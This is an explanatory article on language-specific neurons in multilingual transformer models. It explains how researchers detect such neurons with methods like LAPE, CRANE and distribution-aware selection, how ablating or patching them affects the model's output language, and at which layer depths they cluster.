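# Language-specific neurons and features in multilingual language models: where they sit and how they affect the language a model writes in

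## What is a language-specific neuron?

A language-specific neuron is a unit inside a multilingual language model that is active mainly on text in one language, or in a few related ones. A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

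Many language models can write in several languages after training on very uneven amounts of each. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* that 89.7% of the training text for Meta's Llama 2 (2023) was English, while German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese each made up 0.1 or 0.2%. Researchers look for language-specific neurons to learn how one set of weights keeps these languages apart and how the model selects one to write in. They need access to a model's weights, so nearly all of this research is on open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

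### One token through one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same structure. The model first looks up a vector for each token. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector that each token position carries through the stack. Every layer changes it twice, both times by addition. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the two steps roughly as follows, leaving out the rescaling that precedes each:

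$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + h(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention moves information between positions. It scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the residual stream at the current position. The feed-forward layer, $h$, then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with an output vector $e_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

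In its plain form the feed-forward layer is two matrices with a simple function between them. Writing $x$ for its input:

$$h = \text{act}(xW_1)\,W_2$$

$W_1$ expands the vector to a larger inner dimension, act transforms each resulting number separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The oldest common choice of act is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU and Swish are smoother curves that dip slightly below zero.

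Neuron $j$ is one unit of the inner dimension. It consists of column $j$ of $W_1$, the function act, and row $j$ of $W_2$. The better the current state matches the column, the larger the neuron's activation $a_j$, a single number for each token position. The neuron multiplies its row, $v_j$, by this activation, and the layer's output is the sum of the results over all neurons, $h = \sum_j a_j v_j$.

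*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) uses this sum to calculate how a neuron changes the output. Adding $a_j v_j$ to the stream multiplies the weight of token $w$ by $\exp(a_j\, e_w \cdot v_j)$, before the model rescales all the weights to sum to one. If $e_w \cdot v_j$ is 0.5 and the activation is 2, the weight of $w$ grows by a factor of about 2.7. A token whose output vector points away from $v_j$ loses weight. One row in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, raises the weights of "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and a row that raised the weights of common German word pieces would make German output more likely in the same way. Not every row is this easy to interpret. Annotators could match 37% of the top-scoring tokens in GPT-2's rows to some concept, against 16% for random vectors. The calculation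 also covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers.

Most recent models use a gated version, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced to transformers:

$$h = (\text{act}(xW_1) \otimes xW_3)\,W_2$$

Here $\otimes$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron now has two input templates, a gate from $W_1$ and a linear input from $W_3$, and its activation is the product of how well the input matches each one. Shazeer found that gating improved prediction at equal size but offered no explanation.

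Gating complicates what it means for a neuron to be active. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that when the gate matches strongly and the linear input is strongly negative, the activation is strongly negative. The same neuron can therefore add its output row in one context and subtract it in another. Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5, OLMo and Gemma all have gated layers. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), whose definition many later studies follow, counts a neuron as activated whenever the gate part, $\text{act}(xW_1)_j$, exceeds zero. By this definition, a neuron could be equally "active" on French and Spanish while adding its output row for one language and subtracting it for the other.

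The word "neuron" also means different things in different papers. Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, or roughly 11,000 in each of its 32 layers. Kojima and colleagues count 1,359,872 in the same model, which matches the number of outputs of all the weight matrices in the layers, including attention. A figure such as "1% of neurons" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which count it uses.

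### Why a neuron is not a feature

A single neuron often responds to more than one kind of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who tested it only on Korean and English prose might well label it a Korean neuron, but switching it off would also disrupt how the model handles citations.

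The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store more properties than it has dimensions, if few of them occur at once. The drawback is interference, since each active property also registers faintly as others. In the paper's simplest example, a network had to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

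A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents something. It may coincide with a single neuron or spread over many. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found a clear example of spreading. Three neurons in one layer responded to the phrase "social security", but each also fired on various unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. Only the sum of their activations separated "social security" from almost everything else. Because features can spread over many neurons, Bricken and colleagues looked for them by training a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, and studied 4,096 features in a layer of 512 neurons.

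Language may be more likely than many other properties to be represented by single neurons. Gurnee and colleagues expected that properties of a whole passage, such as being in French, would matter at so many tokens that avoiding interference would justify a dedicated neuron. They found neurons that appeared to be dedicated, but stress that this is hard to prove. Their French neuron also fires on French names in non-French text, and no sample of text can rule out a rare second use.

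### Interventions and measures

Watching activations shows what a neuron responds to. To learn what it does, researchers change its activation while the model runs and see what happens. Replacing $a_j$ with a new value $\tilde a_j$ adds $(\tilde a_j - a_j)\,v_j$ to the residual stream, so the common interventions on a neuron differ only in the value they put in:

- Zeroing sets the activation to 0. It is the most common form of ablation, the general term for switching a unit off.
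- Mean-patching sets it to the neuron's average over other inputs, such as texts in another language.
- Setting to a fixed value forces the neuron to a level typical of the language one wants. Kojima and colleagues use the neuron's median on texts in that language.
- Adding raises or lowers the activation by a chosen amount. One can also add a vector directly to the residual stream without going through any neuron.

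Zeroing and mean-patching can give different results. Imagine a neuron whose activation is about 2 on all text and rises to 5 on German. Zeroing removes the German signal, but it also removes the constant 2. Later layers may rely on that constant, so removing it can cause damage unrelated to German. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) used mean-patching, which they called mean ablation, in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* because it preserves such constants.

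The usual measure of damage is loss or perplexity. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and perplexity is its exponential:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. A percentage change in loss does not equal the percentage change in perplexity. If the loss is 3.0, an 8% rise to 3.24 raises perplexity by 27%.

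Perplexity is measured on existing text. For text the model writes itself, the usual measure is language accuracy, the share of outputs that a language classifier assigns to the intended language. Kojima and colleagues used the classifier fastText and accepted an output when its score for the target language exceeded 0.5. Language accuracy doesn't measure whether the output makes sense. When Kojima and colleagues forced the Spanish units of XGLM, another multilingual model from Meta, to their typical values for Spanish, one output was a list of South American countries that kept repeating itself. A classifier may well accept that as Spanish. Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10, which catches failures of this kind.

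### Responding, being needed and controlling

Calling a neuron "French" can mean any of three things, and each needs its own test.

- The neuron responds to French: its activation on French text differs from its activation on other text. Recording activations is enough to establish this.
- The model needs the neuron for French: ablating it makes French predictions worse, and does so more than for other languages.
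- The neuron controls the output language: changing its activation makes the model write French where it would have written something else, or stop writing French where it would have continued.

None of these implies the next. Zhang and colleagues note that a later layer can cancel a strong activation, so a neuron may respond reliably without affecting the output. Ablation on French text tests whether the model can continue a passage that is already in French. Because the preceding words indicate the language, the model may become worse at predicting French without becoming more likely to switch to another language. A neuron may also carry language information even if ablating it has no effect, since other neurons may carry the same information and compensate for its loss.

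### Single neurons before 2024

Early work on neurons in multilingual models mostly looked for what languages have in common. It used encoders such as m-BERT and XLM-R, which turn a sentence into vectors and do not write text. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) covers 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories, including number, case and tense. For each category, it compares the 50 most informative units in each language with those in the other languages. On average, about 20% overlapped. In m-BERT, which has 768 units to choose from, about 6.5% would overlap by chance. Sharing was common for number and rare for mood, and closely related languages shared more. These "neurons" were dimensions of the last layer's output vector, not units of a feed-forward layer.

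Kojima and colleagues argue that models that generate text should have more use for language-specific units, since they must turn meaning back into the words of a particular language. In *Unveiling Multilinguality in Transformer Models*, Bhattacharya and Bojar (2023) studied the feed-forward layers of one such model, XGLM. They gave it the same sentences in Czech and English and recorded which neurons were most active. Some neurons separated the two languages. English prefixes activated considerably more neurons than Czech prefixes did, though XGLM's training data contained about 93 times as much English as Czech. The study did not alter any neurons, so it shows how they respond to each language but not whether they affect the model's output.

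Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers that each took a single neuron as input, the extreme case of what they call sparse probing. They used Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes from the research group EleutherAI. They then ablated neurons that identified a language well, including one for French, by fixing them at zero. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, ablating a single neuron raised the loss on French sequences by 8% on average and barely changed it in other contexts. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

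Quirke and colleagues followed up by tracing a German neuron, number 669 in layer 3 of the 70-million-parameter model, through training. In the finished model, holding the neuron at its average value on English text raised the loss on German by more than 10%. At checkpoint 20, early in training, the same intervention raised it by only 0.4%, although the neuron was already good at telling German from English. In all, 229 neurons identified German accurately at some point in training, many of them only briefly, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect. This is the clearest early evidence that a neuron can respond to a language without the model needing it.

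Quirke and colleagues also found that neuron 669's output row directly raises the scores of frequent German tokens and leaves frequent English ones almost unchanged. The neuron also affects German prediction indirectly through later layers, where some neurons recognise and continue common German token sequences only if neuron 669 is active. Ablating neuron 669 more than doubled the loss on a set of three-token sequences chosen because they depended on it. Oddly, the model could already predict these sequences before the dependence formed, and it hardly improved on them afterwards. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the dependence reduces interference by keeping the German sequence neurons inactive in other languages, but they did not test this.

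Both Pythia studies measured loss on existing text, so they tested whether a model needs certain neurons to predict text in a language, but not whether those neurons control which language it writes in. The drop from 8% to 0.2% also suggested that a single neuron would rarely matter much in larger models. From early 2024, researchers worked with sets of neurons. Tang and colleagues selected about 1% of a model's neurons and zeroed all those belonging to one language together, and Kojima and colleagues set 2,000 units to fixed values at a time.

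## How are language-specific neurons found?

Researchers find language-specific neurons by running text in several languages through a model, scoring every neuron for each language, and keeping the neurons with the most extreme scores. Most scores measure only how a neuron responds to each language. Two methods, parallel detection and CRANE, instead estimate how much each neuron contributes to the model's computation, but none of the scores measures whether a neuron controls the language the model writes in.

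### LAPE: how often a neuron is above zero

The most widely used criterion is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, from Tang and colleagues. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model and recorded how often each neuron was above zero. Call this firing rate $p^k$ for language $k$. LAPE divides each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates over all languages, so that the results add up to one, and then takes their entropy:

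$$\tilde p^k = \frac{p^k}{\sum_m p^m}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k \tilde p^k \ln \tilde p^k$$

The entropy ranges from zero, if the neuron fires in only one language, to the logarithm of the number of languages, if it fires equally often in all of them. Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided they are active enough.

The activity condition is necessary because dividing by the sum hides how often a neuron fires overall. Here are four made-up neurons, with entropies in nats (natural logarithms):

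| Kind of neuron | Firing rates in four languages | Entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in one language | 0.60, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.40 | Low entropy and active enough |
| Rarely active | 0.03, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.40 | Low entropy, but too inactive |
| Active in two languages | 0.60, 0.60, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.84 | Depends on where the 1% cut-off falls |
| Equally active in all | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.39 | Entropy too high |

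The rarely active neuron has the same entropy as the first one because its firing rates are in almost the same proportions, so only the threshold excludes it. Tang and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. A neuron's firing rate has to exceed the threshold in at least one language, and the neuron counts as specific to every language in which it does. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that several languages can therefore share a "language-specific" neuron if its entropy is low enough.

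*Language Arithmetics* (2025) first removes weakly active neurons, then takes the lowest 1 to 5% of the rest. Reversing these steps would leave a smaller set.

Tang and colleagues compared LAPE with three other criteria:

- **Firing rate alone.** A neuron counts as specific to French if it fires on more than 95% of French tokens. This also admits neurons that fire on nearly everything.
- **Average activation.** The entropy formula stays the same, with average activations in place of firing rates.
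- **Parameter change.** They fine-tuned one copy of the model per language on 52,000 instructions and looked for weights that changed unusually little in one or two languages.

Of the sets of neurons tested, only LAPE's did damage mainly in the intended language when switched off. Switching off the Indonesian set chosen by average activation, for example, also hurt Spanish. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) includes an even looser rule as a baseline. It assigns a neuron to a language if the neuron's activation exceeds zero throughout every sentence of that language's data, which gives large sets that overlap between languages.

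Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) raise LAPE's two main limitations in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. The first is that the score depends on which languages are compared. Suppose the first neuron in the table fires at 0.60 on French and also, unknown to the researcher, at 0.50 on Italian. Without Italian in the comparison, its entropy is 0.40 and it looks like a French neuron. Adding Italian raises the entropy to 0.91. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is relative and that it can't work with a single language.

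Second, LAPE uses only the sign of the activation. It treats 0.1 and 5 alike, and it treats every negative value as inactivity.

Mondal and colleagues tried to fix both problems with a score called Activation Probability 90p. It measures how often a neuron's activation exceeds a 90th-percentile threshold instead of zero. They rank the neurons separately for each language and keep a fixed number from the top. The printed formula takes the percentile from the same neuron's activations in the same language. Every neuron would then exceed the threshold 10% of the time, making the ranking meaningless, so the threshold presumably comes from a wider distribution, as their text suggests. Because the score for one language ignores the others, it also doesn't penalise neurons that are strongly active in all languages.

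### Treating each neuron as a language classifier

Kojima and colleagues measured how well a single neuron's activation could identify text in a particular language, such as French. They adapted a method for finding neurons that respond to particular word-level concepts. They replaced the original method's measure, a neuron's highest activation in each text, with its average over all tokens, because they wanted neurons that respond to a language throughout a text and not just to an occasional word.

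They used 500 texts in each of six languages. To test a neuron for French, they ranked all 3,000 texts by the neuron's average activation and computed the average precision of the ranking. This is done by going down the list, noting at each French text what share of the texts so far are French, and averaging those shares. If two of six texts are French, a neuron that ranks them first and second scores 1, and one that ranks them first and fourth scores $(1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75$.

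In the full test, a neuron unrelated to French scores about 0.17, the share of French texts in the collection. A neuron that responds equally to French and Spanish, and less to everything else, scores about 0.5. The criterion therefore penalises neurons shared between languages more directly than LAPE does, though it also depends on which languages are compared.

A neuron whose activation is reliably lowest on French text identifies French as well as one whose activation is reliably highest, but its average precision is low, about 0.09 if it ranks all 500 French texts last. Kojima and colleagues therefore kept both the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest. Unlike LAPE, this method can find neurons whose activation drops on French text.

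The method's weak point is that it uses the same cutoff, 1,000 neurons, for every language and model. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) criticises it for leaving unclear how many neurons to take from each end of the ranking. The paper instead uses the correlation ratio, which measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation is associated with whether the text is in the target language or another one. This puts neurons with high activation for the target language and those with low activation in a single ranking, though researchers still have to choose where to cut it off. The study used 1,000 sentences each in English, Japanese, Dutch, Korean and Italian.

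*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also ranks neurons as classifiers, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text in the target language gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen other text. Scores of 1 and 0 both mean perfect separation, and the study's list of top neurons contains both. One neuron in layer 31 with a score of 1 responds to Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes in religious or formal text, which is much narrower than Arabic as a whole. Many of the neurons may handle some part of a language, such as words of one grammatical class, and the study found no single neuron that controls the output language.

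### Parallel detection: how much the layer changes without the neuron

A neuron can separate languages perfectly and still add almost nothing to the residual stream. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, therefore measured how much a layer's output changes when one removes the neuron. If $T(h)$ is the layer's output for input $h$, and $T_{\setminus j}(h)$ the output without neuron $j$, the neuron's importance for a document is the length of the difference:

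$$\text{Imp}_j = \lVert T_{\setminus j}(h) - T(h) \rVert_2$$

A neuron is specific to a language if its importance reaches a preset threshold in *every* document of that language.

Removing neurons one at a time would be very slow. For a feed-forward layer there is a shortcut, since removing neuron $j$ takes exactly $a_j v_j$ away from the layer's output. At a single token position, its importance is then

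$$\text{Imp}_j = |a_j| \, \lVert v_j \rVert$$

and one can compute this for all neurons at once. That is what "parallel" refers to; the method doesn't need parallel translations. A neuron with an activation of $-3$ counts as much as one with $+3$, and a neuron with a long output row counts for more than one with a short row.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to attention, where a "neuron" is a row or column of a weight matrix. For the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which, they approximated the change in the output by the change in the attention weights.

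The "every document" rule makes the result depend on the amount of text, because each additional passage is another chance for a neuron to fall below the threshold. Zhao and colleagues used 180,000 passages of web text for English, 50,000 for French and 20,000 each for Chinese, Spanish and Russian, so at the same threshold the English test was the strictest.

A more serious problem is that the rule never compares languages. A neuron that is important for all text, whatever its language, would pass in every language. Zhao and colleagues address this in an appendix with an experiment on Mistral 7B and a set of maths problems in several languages. They switched off the detected neurons, except those in the attention parts of the middle layers, and then repeated the test while sparing some of the shared ones:

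| Neurons switched off | Change in English accuracy | Change in non-English accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All detected neurons | +0.2 points | −8.0 points |
| All except those shared with English | −0.2 points | −6.1 points |
| All except those shared by every language | −0.4 points | −7.6 points |

English barely changed in any version. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the shared neurons are a subset of the language-specific ones, and that general reasoning relies on neurons the method does not detect.

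The rule itself therefore does not exclude neurons that are necessary for every language. The appendix shows that such neurons account for little of the damage in this one test. They make up only 0.02% of the model, compared with the roughly 0.13% that Zhao and colleagues switched off in their main experiment. Leaving them on could hardly have changed the result much unless they were unusually important, so the test is weak evidence of what they do.

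### Separating specific, related and general neurons

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, start by noting that LAPE's classification has no accurate category for the many neurons that are highly active in several languages but not in all. These neurons are not general, and calling them "language-specific" is misleading.

They changed the score and added a count. The score is LAPE's entropy minus a bonus for a high firing rate:

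$$\text{score} = -\sum_k \tilde p^k \ln \tilde p^k - \lambda \max_k p^k$$

An automatic procedure sets $\lambda$ for each model. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the active neuron with rates (0.60, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) gets a score of 0.22, while the rarely active one with rates (0.03, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001) stays at 0.40. The score itself separates these two neurons, which have the same entropy under LAPE. As before, the method selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores.

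Neurons can be classified by counting the languages in which their firing rate is among the top 5% of all rates. A neuron that meets this threshold in exactly one language is language-specific, one that meets it in several but not all is language-related, and one that meets it in all is general. A neuron with rates of 0.60 in French and Spanish and 0.02 in other languages would be language-related if 0.60 is in the top 5%, whereas LAPE might list it under both French and Spanish.

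Zhang, Lai and colleagues also changed the text, recording activations on answers to maths problems in ten languages because they wanted neurons that matter for reasoning. They used two 7-billion-parameter models that others had fine-tuned for multilingual maths. Recording the firing rates on one of their two problem sets took 25 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. When they switched to the second set, the language-related neurons overlapped with the first set's by 92.3% and the language-specific neurons by 80.7%. They regard this as stable, but about a fifth of the language-specific neurons changed even though both sets consist of maths problems. Moving from maths to news or conversation might change more.

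The three-way split has LAPE's other limits. It counts only how often a neuron's activation is above zero, and its labels depend on which languages are compared. For example, a "specific" neuron can become "related" when a similar language is added.

### CRANE: tracing the output back to neurons

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, object to using any activation statistic to find language-specific neurons, because a neuron that is active on a language may not be necessary for it. Their method has three steps.

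The first method, relevance propagation, runs the model on a text and distributes an output score backwards through the layers. Each unit passes its share of the score to the units that fed into it, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Every feed-forward neuron gets a relevance value for each text, which estimates how much it contributed to that output. Unlike the importance in parallel detection, relevance takes later layers into account.

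In the second step, Le and Li collect a neuron's relevance over many texts in one language and compute the kurtosis of the resulting distribution:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Here $R$ is the relevance, $\mu$ its mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie very far from the rest. The method rescales kurtosis within each layer and identifies neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others.

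Kurtosis is an odd choice for measuring necessity, because it picks out neurons that matter in occasional bursts and does not register the size of a steady contribution. A neuron that is needed for a language all the time would arguably make a steady contribution. Suppose a neuron contributes one unit to one French text in a hundred and nothing to the other 99. Its kurtosis is about 98. Another neuron contributes substantially to every French text, and its contributions are normally distributed. Its kurtosis is 3, and it would still be 3 if all its contributions were ten times larger.

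Le and Li use kurtosis only to choose candidates, and they say that other statistics may capture different aspects. In the third step, they test the candidates by setting them to zero and checking whether this harms the target language more than the others. They did this for English, Chinese and Vietnamese, selecting the neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The results vary considerably by language. Le and Li's selectivity score is high when the damage is large and falls mainly on the target language. On language-understanding tests, the score was 0.47 for the Vietnamese set and 0.06 for an equal number of random neurons. For Chinese it was 0.08, lower than the 0.15 for random neurons, so the third step did not confirm the Chinese candidates on those tests. This step also tests each set as a whole, so even a successful set may contain many neurons that contribute nothing.

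### Comparing whole distributions

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) returns to activations but uses all their values instead of a count above zero. For each neuron and language, it builds a histogram of the gate activation over 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. It then compares every pair of languages by how much their histograms overlap:

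$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p_k(v),\, p_{k'}(v)\big)\, dv$$

Here $p_k(v)$ is the density of activation value $v$ in language $k$, not a firing rate. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no values in common.

The next step divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. If this overlap is below a threshold, the method selects the neuron and assigns it to the smaller group. The threshold is the 1st percentile of these values across all neurons, which was 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model. A selected neuron is called a single-language neuron if its group contains one language and a multi-language neuron if it contains more.

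For example, a neuron's activation might be normally distributed in each of four languages, with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a mean of 2 for French, Spanish and Chinese but 3 for Japanese. The activation is practically always positive, so all four firing rates are 1, LAPE's entropy is at its maximum of 1.39, and LAPE rejects the neuron. But the Japanese distribution overlaps with each of the others by only 0.21, while those three overlap completely, so distribution-aware selection separates Japanese from the rest and keeps the neuron.

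The neurons it found follow four patterns. Some have positive activations only for the target language, which is the case LAPE was designed for, and some have negative activations only for the target language. The others have positive activations for all languages or negative activations for all languages, and the target language differs only in activation level.

Negative values matter mostly for English. In three models, between 63 and 72% of the single-language neurons for English had a negative average activation on English text. For the six other languages, the figure was at most 9%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the English neurons averaged 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages, so many of them seem to be specific to English because they are less active on it. LAPE can't find such neurons because it selects for low entropy. A neuron that fires on 5% of English tokens and 60% of tokens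 in each of six other languages has an entropy of 1.84, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven languages.

Several choices in the method mattered little. Using 50 histogram bins instead of 400 gave almost the same neurons, and so did three other measures of how much two distributions differ in shape. But two measures that account for how far apart the distributions lie in activation units favoured neurons with large activations. The sets they selected were only about half as similar to the original set and were less selective when patched.

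The results still depend on which languages are compared. Most neurons that respond to Chinese also respond to Japanese, so they count as multi-language neurons when both languages are included, and only 27 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B remain specific to Chinese. The method also assumes that a neuron belongs to the smaller group of languages. This works well for English neurons that become less active on English text, but it would also label a neuron as English-specific if it handled something that six languages share and English lacks.

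### Measuring at the gate or at the product

In a gated layer, one can measure a neuron at its gate or at the product of the gate and the linear input. LAPE, the three-way split and distribution-aware selection normally use the gate. Parallel detection measures what a neuron adds to the layer's output, so it uses the product.

Methods that count values above zero work much better on the gate than on the product of the gate and the linear input, even though the product is what the rest of the model receives. Suppose a neuron's gate is positive on 60% of French tokens and 2% of English ones, and slightly negative on the rest, while its linear input is positive half the time regardless of the gate. The product is positive when the gate and the linear input have the same sign, which happens half the time whether the gate is positive or negative. The product's firing rate is therefore 50% in both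 languages, so it doesn't show that the gate is positive more often on French.

Real models behave almost exactly like this. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate is positive about 25% of the time on average, ranging from 16% to 48% across layers. The product is positive 50% of the time in every layer, to within 0.2 percentage points.

To see how much this matters, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* selected neurons by each method at both sites and then mean-patched them at the gate. The table gives the average selectivity on Wikipedia text, the rise in loss on the target language divided by the average rise on the others:

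| Model and selection site | LAPE | Three-way split, language-specific | Distribution-aware, single-language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, gate | 22.8 | 126.0 | 273.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, product | 4.5 | 13.3 | 193.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B, gate | 28.2 | 89.5 | 296.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B, product | 7.4 | 8.8 | 187.3 |

LAPE and the three-way split lose 74 to 90% of their selectivity when neurons are selected using the product instead. Distribution-aware selection loses 29 to 37%, because the product's distribution can still differ between languages when its sign does not. Patching at the product as well lowers selectivity further, to 97.2 for distribution-aware selection in Llama-3.1-8B, because averages there differ less between languages and mean-patching therefore changes less.

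### How far the methods agree

Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. For the same seven languages, LAPE selects 4,587 of them and distribution-aware selection finds 2,972 single-language neurons. The two sets share 989 neurons, compared with about 30 expected by chance, so the methods clearly detect something in common. But the shared neurons make up only 22% of LAPE's set and 33% of the other. In SmolLM3-3B, a smaller open model, the sets contain 3,962 and 2,254 neurons and share 749. These figures somewhat understate the agreement because they leave out the multi-language neurons that distribution-aware selection also finds (654 in Llama-3.1-8B), some of which LAPE may select too.

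Neurons selected by both LAPE and the distribution-aware method have the most language-specific effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, mean-patching these neurons raised the loss on the target language about 200 times as much as on other languages. The ratio was 75 for neurons selected only by the distribution-aware method and 5 for those selected only by LAPE. Mean-patching favors the distribution-aware method, which selects neurons whose activations differ between languages, but a gap this large suggests that many of LAPE's neurons are only weakly specific to one language.

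Mondal and colleagues found even less agreement. In Llama 3.1 and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral Nemo, the neurons LAPE selected were "largely disjoint" from those their percentile score selected. This comparison is less well controlled because they computed the two scores on different sets of languages. Even so, two studies of "the Chinese neurons" in the same model may examine mostly different neurons, and a result for one set may not hold for the other.

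## At which depths do they sit?

Most language-specific neurons sit in the second half of a model's layers. Some models have another group in the first few layers, with few language-specific neurons in between. Most studies from 2024 found both groups, which gives a U-shaped distribution. In several newer models, the early group is small or almost absent, for reasons that are still unclear.

### Counts by layer

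Tang and colleagues found the U shape with LAPE in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 80 layers. Counting from 1, the second layer holds about 7,000 language-specific neurons, layers 5 to 47 hold about 100 each, and the last four hold between 1,364 and 1,878 each. These figures count a neuron once for every language it belongs to.

The late neurons sit at different depths in different languages. Layers 54 to 64 contain 27% of the French neurons but only 10% of the Chinese ones, while the last four layers contain 16% of the French neurons and 29% of the Chinese. Japanese resembles Chinese, and Spanish resembles French. Vietnamese has the largest early group, with 32% of its neurons in the second layer alone.

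The same study, which made the U shape well known, did not find it in BLOOM, an openly released multilingual model. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the first four of the 30 layers hold no language-specific neurons, and the last five hold 89% of them.

Later work found more models where the neurons are distributed as in BLOOM. *Language Arithmetics* applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and two sizes of Aya-Expanse, a model family built for multilingual use. In Llama-3.1-8B the neurons concentrate in layers 17 to 28 (counting from 0), with a peak at layers 27 and 28 and only small bumps around layers 3–4 and 8–9. The distribution is similar in the other models. Most neurons for Germanic languages are around layers 24 to 26, while those for Tibetan and Chinese are the most concentrated in the deep layers.

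*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* provides a direct check, because it counts neurons by layer in Llama-3.1-8B under several criteria, with other texts and only seven languages. The shares below come from adding up its counts and those of Tang and colleagues:

| Model (number of layers) | Criterion | In the first five layers | In the second half |
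|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | LAPE | 27% | 65% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | LAPE | 28% | 59% |
| Llama 2 70B (80) | LAPE | 24% | 66% |
| BLOOM 7B (30) | LAPE | under 0.1% | over 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | LAPE | 4% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Three-way split, language-specific | 3% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Distribution-aware, single-language | 5% | 93% |
| SmolLM3-3B (36) | LAPE | 12% | 84% |
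| SmolLM3-3B (36) | Three-way split, language-specific | 16% | 82% |
| SmolLM3-3B (36) | Distribution-aware, single-language | 12% | 86% |

The paper's description of the distributions as U-shaped fits Llama-3.1-8B only loosely. The model's first five layers hold 3 to 5% of the neurons, whereas an even spread across all 32 layers would put 16% there. The only early peak is in layer 3, where LAPE selects 90 neurons and the distribution-aware method selects 91. The two sets share 34 neurons, a larger proportion than at the late peak, so the early peak is probably real. SmolLM3-3B comes closer to a U. Its first five layers hold 12 to 16% of the neurons, about what an even spread would give, but the next 13 layers hold only 2 to 4%.

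Neurons that respond to several languages sit even later. In Llama-3.1-8B, a quarter of the multi-language neurons are in the final layer, compared with 8% of the single-language ones.

### Does the detection method produce the pattern?

LAPE applies one activity threshold to the whole model, which favours layers whose neurons fire often. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average firing rate falls from 38% in layer 0 to 16% in layer 17, then rises to 48% in layer 31. The threshold may therefore partly explain why LAPE finds so few language-specific neurons in the middle layers.

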